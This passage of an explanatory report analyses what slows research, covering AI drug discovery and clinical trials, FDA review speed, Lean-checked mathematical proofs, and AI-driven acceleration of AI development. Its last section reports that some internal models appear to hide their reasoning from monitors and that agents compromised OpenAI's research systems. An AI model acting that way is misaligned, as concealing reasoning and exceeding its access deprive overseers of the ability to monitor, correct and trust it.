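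The Phase I result is stronger, and *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the contrast to what each phase tests. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, for example whether the body absorbs and tolerates it, and AI has become good at designing molecules with such properties. Phase II tests the biological idea behind it, and even a perfectly designed molecule will fail if blocking its target doesn't help patients. Andreas Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, object that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely, so part of the Phase I advantage may reflect the choice of targets.

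Faster discovery has not obviously sent more drugs into development across the industry. BioSpace's *Pharma Pipeline Stalls for First Time in Decades* reports that Citeline's count of drugs in development fell in 2026, and that the total has probably been fairly flat for several years after allowing for changes in counting. Individual companies, however, run more attempts. Insilico, for example, has nominated 31 candidates, of which 13 have clearance for human trials and one has reached Phase III.

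### Fewer failures or faster discovery

Faster discovery helps little if the drug then fails. Exscientia and Sumitomo finished exploratory research on DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, in less than 12 months, compared with an industry average of about 4.5 years. The drug entered human trials in January 2020, but the companies had dropped it by 2022.

In BIO's data, 52 percent of drugs pass Phase I, 29 percent of those pass Phase II, 58 percent of those pass Phase III, and regulators approve 91 percent of those. About one in 13 drugs that enter trials therefore becomes a medicine. The table uses these rates and the stage lengths above to compare two improvements for a company that always has ten projects under way. It assumes that failures take as long as successes at each stage and that every discovery project yields a candidate.

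| Change | Time for a successful drug | Drugs entering trials per approval | Average time between approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 years | 12.7 | 11.2 years |
| Discovery takes half as long | 13 years | 12.7 | 9.3 years |
| Phase II success rises from 29% to 40% | 14.5 years | 9.2 | 8.3 years |
| Phase II success doubles to 58% | 14.5 years | 6.4 | 6.0 years |

Halving discovery time shortens each successful cycle by a tenth. A better success rate doesn't shorten the cycle, but even the smaller improvement in the Phase II success rate leads to more approvals than halving discovery time does, because the company spends fewer years on drugs that don't work.

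The comparison still overstates the benefit of faster discovery, since it assumes the company can afford trials for all its extra candidates. If it can afford to send only one drug a year into Phase I, it gets an approval every 12.7 years on average, whether discovery takes three years or 18 months. If Phase II success rises to 40 percent, the average falls to 9.2 years, although the company has to pay for more Phase III trials.

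Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, describes work with Bender and others that used a more detailed model and reached a similar conclusion. They compared equivalent improvements in speed, cost and success across the whole of drug development, and found that higher clinical success, especially around Phase II, had the greatest effect. But much AI work concentrates on finding molecules that bind to a target, because data for this are plentiful.

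### The Covid-19 vaccines

Faster design contributed little to the speed of the fastest development cycle in recent medicine. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus around 10 January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled the design of their messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccine by 13 January. The vaccine gives cells instructions for making one of the virus's proteins, so that the immune system learns to recognise it.

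| Step | Date in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Design settled | 13 January |
| Phase I begins | 16 March |
| Phase II begins | 29 May |
| Phase III begins | 27 July |
| FDA authorises emergency use | 18 December |

Those few days of design depended on years of work on mRNA and related coronaviruses. Even an instant design would have saved less than a week of an 11-month cycle. Most of the time saved came from starting steps before the previous ones had finished. Phase III began 19 weeks after Phase I, whereas the average drug takes almost six years to get that far. Moderna also built up production during the trials.

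This cost money that a normal company would not risk. The US government committed about $2.5 billion to Moderna's vaccine, including $1.5 billion for 100 million doses ordered in August, three months before anyone knew whether it worked. It also backed several rival vaccines, including one from Sanofi and GSK that fell behind after weak results in older adults. Merck gave up on two candidates in January 2021. Since governments needed only a few successes, backing rival vaccines was a good way to save time.

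Moderna's trial had two other advantages that don't transfer easily. It recruited about 30,000 volunteers in three months, because the disease was widely publicized and healthy adults could take part. The virus was also spreading so fast that 196 participants had fallen ill by the main analysis in November. At a tenth of the infection rate, the trial would have needed ten times as many people or ten times as long to count the same number of cases. Lung scarring progresses more slowly, and a bigger budget can't speed it up.

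Overlapping the phases could also work for other drugs, but it would be expensive. Suppose a company spends $60 million on preparing and starting Phase III before it has the Phase II results, and this saves a year if the drug passes. Because 71 percent of drugs fail Phase II, the company would waste an average of $43 million per drug. A drug has about a 15 percent chance of passing Phase II, Phase III and the review, so the overlap pays only if launching a year earlier is worth more than about $280 million. That is plausible for a treatment with very large sales but not for most drugs. AI may eventually make overlapping affordable by predicting Phase II results better, which would lower this threshold. Overlapping also raises an ethical problem, because the company would enroll more patients in a trial of a drug that will probably fail.

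Faster development also left less time to watch for harm. The FDA required a median of two months of follow-up after the last dose before it would authorise a Covid-19 vaccine. Doctors did not recognise the rare cases of heart inflammation after vaccination, mostly in young men, until 2021. A slower trial of the same size would probably have missed this side effect too, because 30,000 people are too few to detect something so rare.

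### Faster decisions at the FDA

The FDA aims to decide on a new drug within ten months under standard review and within six under priority review, which is for drugs that would be a significant improvement. These periods start after a 60-day check of the application, so the targets are 12 and 8 months from submission. Takeda's zasocitinib has priority review. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reported in mid-September 2026 that the review had begun and that a decision was due six months later, in mid-March 2027. The 1.3-year average in BIO's data is longer than either target, probably because some companies have to correct and resubmit their applications.

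In June 2025, the FDA announced national priority vouchers and promised the companies selected to receive them a decision within one to two months. The agency chooses drugs that serve national priorities, such as addressing a public health crisis or increasing domestic manufacturing, and a group of senior staff from different offices reviews each drug together. Saving ten months would shorten the typical 14.5-year cycle by 6 percent, which is more than half the reduction from halving discovery time. Only drugs that had succeeded in trials would be reviewed faster, so little of the time saved would go to drugs that fail.

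Early results are a poor guide to how vouchers work for new medicines. One of the first approvals, in December 2025, took about two months, but it was for making a long-established antibiotic in the United States. A fair evaluation would compare voucher drugs with similar drugs under priority review and also track waits for the other drugs in the queue. If the same reviewers take voucher drugs first, other companies will wait longer, and the average wait may not change.

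The main safety objection is that hurried reviewers will miss problems. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved in the last two months before an FDA deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later or to receive serious new warnings. FDA officials disputed the data, and the drugs still under review near the deadline may have been the more difficult cases. The concern is still reasonable for a programme whose deadline is much shorter than the old one.

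The FDA also uses AI. In June 2025 it gave staff an assistant called Elsa for tasks such as summarising reports of side effects and comparing drug labels. An FDA official said that AI had cut some review tasks from three days to minutes. Saving three days once would shorten a ten-month review by about 1 percent, so the effect depends on how many such tasks the rest of the review has to wait for. In July 2025, CNN reported complaints from FDA employees that Elsa had cited studies that did not exist. If reviewers have to check everything it produces, they will save less time.

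Companies can also use AI to draft their applications faster. Clinical Leader's *Beyond Faster Drafts*, a summary of a white paper from a company that sells such services, warns that adding AI to an unchanged process leaves the same review bottlenecks and handoffs. Rentosertib's plan allows three months for preparing the application, so faster drafting could save three months at most.

### Smaller trials and earlier signals

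Optimists such as Szalay, writing for the OECD, expect AI to help most by selecting the experiments most likely to succeed, so that fewer drugs fail late. If the early success rates of 88 percent in Phase I and 40 percent in Phase II held up, and later stages stayed at the industry average, 18 percent of drugs entering trials would win approval, more than twice the current share.

Better predictions could also make trials smaller, because the number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. If AI could identify patients who respond 1.5 times as strongly to a drug as the average patient, a trial that needed 320 people would need only 142. At rentosertib's planned recruitment pace, the company could enroll them in less than 12 months instead of 26. But if only half of all patients qualified, recruitment would take twice as long, 23 months, so the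 trial would cost much less but finish only three months sooner.

A surrogate endpoint saves time by replacing the outcome that matters with something measurable earlier. In lung fibrosis, breathing capacity after a year already stands in for survival. If regulators accepted a 12-week blood test instead, each patient's part in the trial would be 40 weeks shorter. Shaywitz, who once worked on such measures at Merck, says a surrogate needs substantial validation before a company will even stop a project because of it, and that persuading a regulator is far harder. Researchers have to measure both the surrogate and the final outcome in many patients to know that the surrogate predicts the outcome, so the first drugs to use a new surrogate save little time, and later drugs benefit more. A company that pays for the validation also helps its competitors, which is why Shaywitz suggests that public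 funders and disease foundations may have to contribute.

Sceptics doubt that better predictions are close. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, argues that researchers don't understand human biology well enough for AI to find cures in existing data. In Shaywitz's summary of her view, AI now designs excellent molecules, but often for the wrong targets. About a quarter of the drug-target pairs in development in 2024 involved 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. Tools that design molecules faster will add more drugs for these targets unless companies also look for new targets. If one of the 37 turns out not to matter in a disease, all the drugs aimed at it for that disease will fail. Santoro (2026) argues on economic grounds that finding molecules was never the costly, failure-prone part of making a medicine.

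Others see organising trials as the obstacle. Bijan Salehizadeh of the investment firm NaviMed Capital told Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, that he feared AI would handle statistics and FDA submissions, but not negotiating with hundreds of hospitals and enrolling patients. For rentosertib, that work takes up more than half the time between the first Phase III patient and the hoped-for approval. Standard contracts, a single ethics review for all hospitals and software that finds eligible patients in medical records could shorten it now, because it depends on institutions and not on unknown biology. If these measures doubled the pace of recruitment, rentosertib's results would arrive 13 months sooner.

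## Mathematics with machine-checked proofs

A mathematical proof needs no patients, laboratory or factory, and a single attempt usually costs too little to need its own grant. The slowest stage used to be review by other mathematicians, who had to check every step. A computer can now do this if the proof is in a suitable form, so mathematics has fewer stages that can delay a result than almost any other kind of research.

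### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs. Every step of a proof must follow from the axioms or from results that Lean has already checked, many of them in a shared library called Mathlib. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. The check is the same whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof.

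Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asks about such a proof: whether the code compiles, whether it proves the stated theorem, whether it relies on a bug in Lean's kernel, and whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Computers can do most of the checking for the first three, but a person has to answer the last. For natural numbers, for instance, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula with a minus sign may not mean what its author intended.

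A theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof. One of OpenAI's recent papers takes 199 pages to prove a result about the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of prime numbers. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the Lean statement of that result is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so there is little room for a mistake in the statement.

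Machine checking can be fast even for a very long proof, as it was for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the same function. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. On 20 November 2026 he released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes four checks on university servers: compiling all the code, listing the axioms it uses, replaying it through the kernel, and checking it with a second, independently written kernel. All four had finished without errors by 21 November. That day the Lean community declared its "full confidence" in the proof, as quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000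 pages, which would have taken a referee 68 years to read at ten pages a day.

### How many open problems AI has resolved

Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, used zbMATH Open, the main index of the mathematical literature, to rank open problems by how often paper titles and abstracts mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four. The table extends the comparison to the top 300.

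| Rank of problem | Resolved 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 | Increase in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47 times |

The number of mentions doesn't measure difficulty or importance, but the increase is so large that it would probably remain under another ranking. AI also solved problems that a lucky example could not settle. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of the results that people found over the past decade.

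The last column measures throughput, so a 57-fold increase doesn't mean that each problem took a fifty-seventh of the time. Part of the increase may also be temporary, because a much stronger model can quickly solve the old problems within its reach, leaving the harder ones.

### Four thousand problems at three hours each

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to an unreleased model. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI presents 63 percent of the 372, or about 234, as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. The problems presented as fully solved are about 6 percent of those the model tried, and more than 90 percent of those it tried led to no published result.

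According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Binder assumes that solving one of these problems would take a person at least as much work as an average paper, which he puts at 0.37 years of full-time research.

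A mathematician who spent 0.37 years on each of 4,000 problems would need almost 1,500 years, while a model that spent three hours on each, one at a time, would need 16 months. Most of the time saved therefore comes from shorter attempts, and running them in parallel removes most of the remaining 16 months. This comparison is rough because the three-hour figure measures computing, not calendar time, and the failed attempts may have taken longer than the successful ones.

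If the failures also took three hours each, OpenAI used about 51 hours of computing for every problem it fully solved, which is still very little. Binder estimates that solving a problem cost $110 on average, based on nine problems with usable data, and that writing a proof in Lean cost $940, based on 49. Checking may therefore cost several times as much as solving, although the two averages cover different problems. The exceptions cost far more, such as OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for fluid flow, which Binder estimates at $2.7 million.

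The laboratories have not published enough to make these estimates precise. Binder writes that they do not release the computing figures he needed and are inconsistent about releasing data from which he could estimate them. OpenAI didn't state in its announcement whether the three hours include earlier failed runs on the same problem. Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. For an earlier set of ten solutions, theHigherGeometer (2026) repeats a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems.

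The hardest problems can still take many rounds of work. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude through repeated attempts at the Riemann hypothesis. Parallel work also leads to duplication. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the difficulty of algebraic calculations. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the techniques look similar.

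### A linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees

On the same day, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network at the lowest total cost, such as the cheapest cables that join a group of towns. An algorithm runs in linear time if its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists already had a linear-time algorithm that made random choices, but the best one without random choices was slower than linear by a factor that grows so slowly that it makes almost no practical difference. Closing that gap had been an open problem for decades.

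Khanna and colleagues wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra). They then verified the proof, simplified it and made it clearer.

Aaronson's account shows when this cycle ended but not how long it took, because it gives no date for the first prompt. The preceding decades shouldn't be counted as one cycle, since they include many separate attempts and long periods when nobody was working on the problem. A fairer comparison for the AI-assisted attempt is one like that of Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who spent roughly two years on the problem without solving it.

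The time from publication to use by others is easier to establish, and it was about a week at most. The original paper proved that the number of comparisons between links grows in proportion to the number of links, m. Eriksson then worked out an explicit upper limit of 944m comparisons. Before the end of November, *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Bosagh Zadeh, 2026) had reduced this limit to 5.824m and proved that some networks need more than 1.641m. For a network with a million links, the guaranteed maximum fell from 944 million comparisons to under 6 million, and no future algorithm can lower it by more than a factor of about 3.5.

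Bosagh Zadeh adapted part of the original method, which requires understanding the method, not just trusting the theorem. The authors' work on simplifying the proof probably helped. Another paper from the same month, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), also cites the result and includes its own Lean files.

### How long referees used to take

Before AI, mathematicians could take years to accept a major proof. The table compares three well-known cases with the Riemann hypothesis.

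| Proof | Made public | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Andrew Wiles) | June 1993 | Published in May 1995, after Wiles had repaired a gap |
| Kepler conjecture (Thomas Hales) | 1998 | Published in 2005 |
| Poincaré conjecture (Grigori Perelman) | November 2002 to July 2003 | Other mathematicians completed detailed accounts in 2006 |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | 20 November 2026 | Machine checks finished on 21 November 2026 |

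These proofs were unusually difficult, so they don't show how long an ordinary paper took. Some of the time also went to repairs rather than reading, since Wiles needed about a year to fix the gap.

The Kepler conjecture concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres, and Hales's proof relied on long computer calculations. After about four years, a panel of 12 referees reported that they were 99 percent certain the proof was correct but could not check all the calculations. Hales then led a project, completed in 2014, to write the proof in a form that a computer could verify. Computers could check proofs long before the current AI models existed, but preparing a proof for checking could take a team more than a decade until AI made that preparation fast and cheap.

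Proofs written only in ordinary mathematical prose still need careful readers. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), OpenAI had Lean proofs of the main results in 300 (42 percent) of its 719 October manuscripts. Within two days, OpenAI had removed three papers because of a sign error and revised more than a dozen others. Lean would normally catch a sign error in a proof.

AI can also help readers find mistakes faster. Alessandro Masullo's 940-page human-written draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared online at about the same time as Alpöge's release. Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems in it within hours. If those problems are real, AI has saved the referees months of reading, and Masullo can start repairing the proof much sooner.

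### Understanding a proof and using it

Lean can confirm a proof that nobody understands, whereas a referee who accepts a proof has usually understood at least part of it. The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The paper had a Lean certificate, but Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for much of her career, found it impossible to read without AI help. When she asked the model Astra to state clearly what one part of the construction achieved, it assembled the answer from claims scattered across the paper.

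Other readers may have an advantage because they already know a technique used in a proof. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes recognising a technique he had used himself in two of OpenAI's solutions, which were to very different problems. But few people know each specialised technique, and they now have much more to read. If each of the 719 manuscripts took one expert a month to understand, all of them would take about 60 years of expert time. One person would need about 30 years just to post them on arXiv, which has a limit of two submissions a month. OpenAI published them in its own online repository.

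Explaining the Riemann proof has already taken longer than checking it. By 22 November, Rubinstein had a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI tools, but it still relied on 13 statements it did not prove. A shortened Lean proof followed on 25 November. There was still no complete explanation for human readers on that date, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026). Torres reports that Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

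Mathematicians don't have to wait for an explanation to use the theorem. Many earlier papers prove that something is true if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and their conclusions now hold without that condition. But to use a proof's method on a new problem, somebody has to know how it works, or an AI model has to apply it. OpenAI's models already build on their own results. The October proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions depends on two other new papers in the same release. Such chains can grow quickly, but an error in one paper that nobody has checked in Lean would also undermine the papers that depend on it.

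Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results. One is a faster way to calculate the Fourier transform, which engineers use constantly to process sound and images, but he does not expect anyone to adopt the new method soon because the theoretical improvement is so small.

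## Research inside AI companies

Companies that develop AI models also use them to build the next ones. Researchers first test ideas for a new model, such as a better algorithm or a new source of training data, on small models. The ideas that work go into a large training run. The run begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and continues with reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and earns rewards for success. The company then evaluates the model and decides whether to release it.

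Small experiments, training and most evaluations run on specialised processors, and researchers have to wait for them to finish. Companies rarely publish how long this work takes. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then tested and refined it for seven months before releasing it in March 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that pre-training its V3 model in 2024 took less than two months on 2,048 processors. A tool that writes code faster would not have shortened that pre-training unless the code also used the processors more efficiently.

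### Choosing better experiments

Suppose a researcher needs ten experiments, one after another, to find an improvement, and each takes one day to program and four days to run. The search lasts 50 days. An agent that programs instantly would cut it to 40 days. An agent that chooses experiments well enough to need only five would cut it to 25, because skipping an experiment saves its running time as well as its programming time.

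Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured this skill on eight open-ended research tasks, in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. One published sample task is to pick the best tenth of a large pool of raw web text in nine languages for training a small model. The AI model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same in every attempt, wrote the code and ran it on a single processor for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent and had no AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the standard for comparison.

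Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert standard, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. It needed roughly 17 hours of processor time to match a result that took the expert 40. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The 40 hours include only the time when the processor is busy, not thinking or programming, so the factor of 2.3 applies to the running time of experiments and not to the whole project. Because each attempt ran one experiment at a time, this is a saving in sequential work, which a company can't get by buying more processors. As Jaffe and Sherburn explain, a longer run allows more rounds of learning, while a bigger cluster only allows more experiments per round.

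Recent models have mainly become quicker at reaching a good result. Their efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of models' final results has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023.

Real research is also messier than these tasks, which gave quick and reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the older Opus 5.0 fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The best human experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result, and a researcher who builds on a lucky result may waste several later rounds. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 AI submissions and found no component new to the literature, but they found none in the experts' submissions either.

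*TasteVal* also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between two proposals for AI safety research at a time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, while people agreed with each other an estimated 77 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and with only 92 pairs, the model's higher score could be luck.

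### Work that nobody would have done

The clearest evidence of added attempts comes from Anthropic's staff. In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts (Anthropic, 2025). The employees estimated that they would not have done 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. They used Claude in 59 percent of their work, which implies that about 16 percent of their total work was extra.

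Much of this work, such as dashboards, documentation and small repairs that employees said they would otherwise have put off, was not aimed at building a better model. But some was exploratory research. One researcher ran many copies of Claude on different approaches to the same problem, and compared this to having "a million horses" instead of a faster car.

For most kinds of task, employees reported a small reduction in time and a larger increase in output. Some spent more time than before because they had to clean up Claude's code. One engineer said that a cycle of building something, scheduling meetings about it and revising it used to take a couple of weeks, and could now take a couple of hours with colleagues in the room. Much of that saving presumably came from not waiting for meetings. All these figures are estimates by employees of a company that sells the tool, and the models they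 used are now more than a year old.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since records began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown too. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

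These are mostly measures of activity, but OpenAI also found signs that researchers spend less time waiting for help. When an experiment fails, researchers often need help from the teams that run the computing systems. Several of those teams reported fewer people at their office hours in 2026, and one stopped holding them. A researcher who gets the answer from an agent doesn't have to wait for the next session. OpenAI doesn't say how much time this saves.

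At Anthropic, contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the average researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with this estimate, which assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. By contrast, one reader of Kwa's post reported testing more product ideas at lower cost but finding good ones about as often as before.

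### A doubled pace of progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures results rather than activity, mainly using a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests. According to Lorica's summary of the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure.

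If AI has doubled the pace at which AI models improve, it has probably made researchers far more than twice as fast, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If algorithms used to supply between half and two thirds of the progress, they must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour must speed up by the square of the speedup in algorithms. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times for algorithms, which gives 4 to 9 times for labour. She raises this to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

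Cotra stresses that this speedup is different from having ten times as many researchers. It is as if each researcher had ten days to work for every calendar day, and she doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring. Ten people do less than ten times the work of one because they duplicate some of each other's work, and hiring more people doesn't remove that duplication.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption that only labour sped up. If AI makes researchers faster, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress in algorithms is proportional to

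labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Labour would have to become 7.4 times as productive to triple progress with unchanged computing power. If computing power for experiments also triples, a threefold gain in labour productivity is enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the explanation, but experiments use a separate part of the budget. But if Anthropic bought the extra power because agents gave it more experiments worth running, AI indirectly caused part of the gain from that power.

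### Time between releases

A doubled pace could mean that new models arrive twice as often, or that each one improves more on the last. Release dates give some idea of which is happening.

| Earlier model | Later model | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 29 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-6 Astra (by October 2026) | 14 months at most |
| Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 14 months |
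| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 5.5 (about September 2026) | 10 months |

OpenAI now raises its main version number at least twice as often as before, but a company can give any model a new number. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI released several important models, including its first reasoning model, o1. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.0 between the last two models in the table. The trend can look steep or flat depending on which releases are counted.

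A company can develop several models at once, so the interval between releases doesn't measure the cycle time either. Measuring the cycle would require the company to publish when it began work on each model.

Shorter intervals can have causes other than AI agents. Reinforcement learning lets a company improve an existing pre-trained model without starting over. According to Epoch AI, which maintains the index, the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. Coding agents came into wide use about a year later, so the pace can nearly double without them. Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the jump in capability with Anthropic's Mythos model might come from an unusually large increase in training computing power that the company could not sustain. Mowshowitz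 (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that later internal models, which METR had access to, make it much harder to dismiss the acceleration as a single jump.

### More AI researchers with the same processors

Some researchers think AI progress could become self-sustaining even without more processors, because each new model would help write better software for the next. To study this possibility for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, the research organisation Forethought asked five AI researchers in March 2024 to imagine that AI had fully automated research while computing power grew no faster than in previous years.

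The argument requires AI to do all the research, including choosing problems. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if AI can do only part of it, people limit how fast the rest gets done. The people Owen interviewed for Epoch AI in *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than generating ideas. AI's recent results in mathematics weaken that objection, though high-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents wrote at OpenAI in August 2026.

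The argument also requires that labour can partly replace experiments. The elasticity of substitution measures how far it can. The table shows how much faster research becomes when only labour grows, using the same kind of formula as the weak-link model of software, with equal weights for labour and computing power.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
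| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| Close to 0 | no gain | no gain |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this number and got opposite answers from two models. In the simpler model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes. The other gives an estimate close to zero after accounting for the increasing computing power needed for experiments at the scale of the best AI models as they grow. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on wages and computing power, and they plan randomised trials to get a better estimate.

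The disagreement is largely about whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. If an improvement that works on a small model nearly always works on a large one, thousands of AI researchers can test their ideas with little compute and save only the best for a large run. But if many improvements fail at full size, they all have to wait for the same few large runs. More efficient software reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, which supports the optimists' case. But companies have tended to use such savings to train larger models, so a realistic test has to be larger too.

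A company with fixed computing power, like a laboratory with more hypotheses than it can test, can still gain by choosing its experiments better. An agent that can predict which experiments will fail helps the company get more from the same processors. *TasteVal* measures this skill, which is a better reason to expect faster progress than the number of agents alone.

Self-sustaining progress also requires each improvement to speed up research enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. Jaffe and Sherburn apply their results to the model from Cunningham and colleagues, who estimate that research effort must grow by about 15 percent for each point on the capabilities index. Reported gains from AI are only about 9 percent. If AI directs all experiments and chooses them better, progress becomes self-sustaining for most plausible values in the model. If a third of research spending still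 goes to people, progress becomes self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call the calculation a naive extrapolation from tasks that use a single processor.

According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. That is evidence against an elasticity currently close to zero, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic has also been adding processors, so its experience is a poor test of what would happen without the additional ones.

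### Deciding whether to release a model

Safety checks have become a larger part of the development cycle. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates spoke to Mills (2026) for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Researchers have struggled to control these models in tests, and some appear to hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security, so checks can delay the start of training as well as the release.

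On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and then restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra further, because the model might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's data, in the following week the processors assigned to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59 percent, while those assigned to other models rose by 17 percent. The increase offset about 85 percent of the decrease, which implies that total use fell by only about 2 percent. The restrictions delayed work on one model, and researchers used the processors for other attempts.

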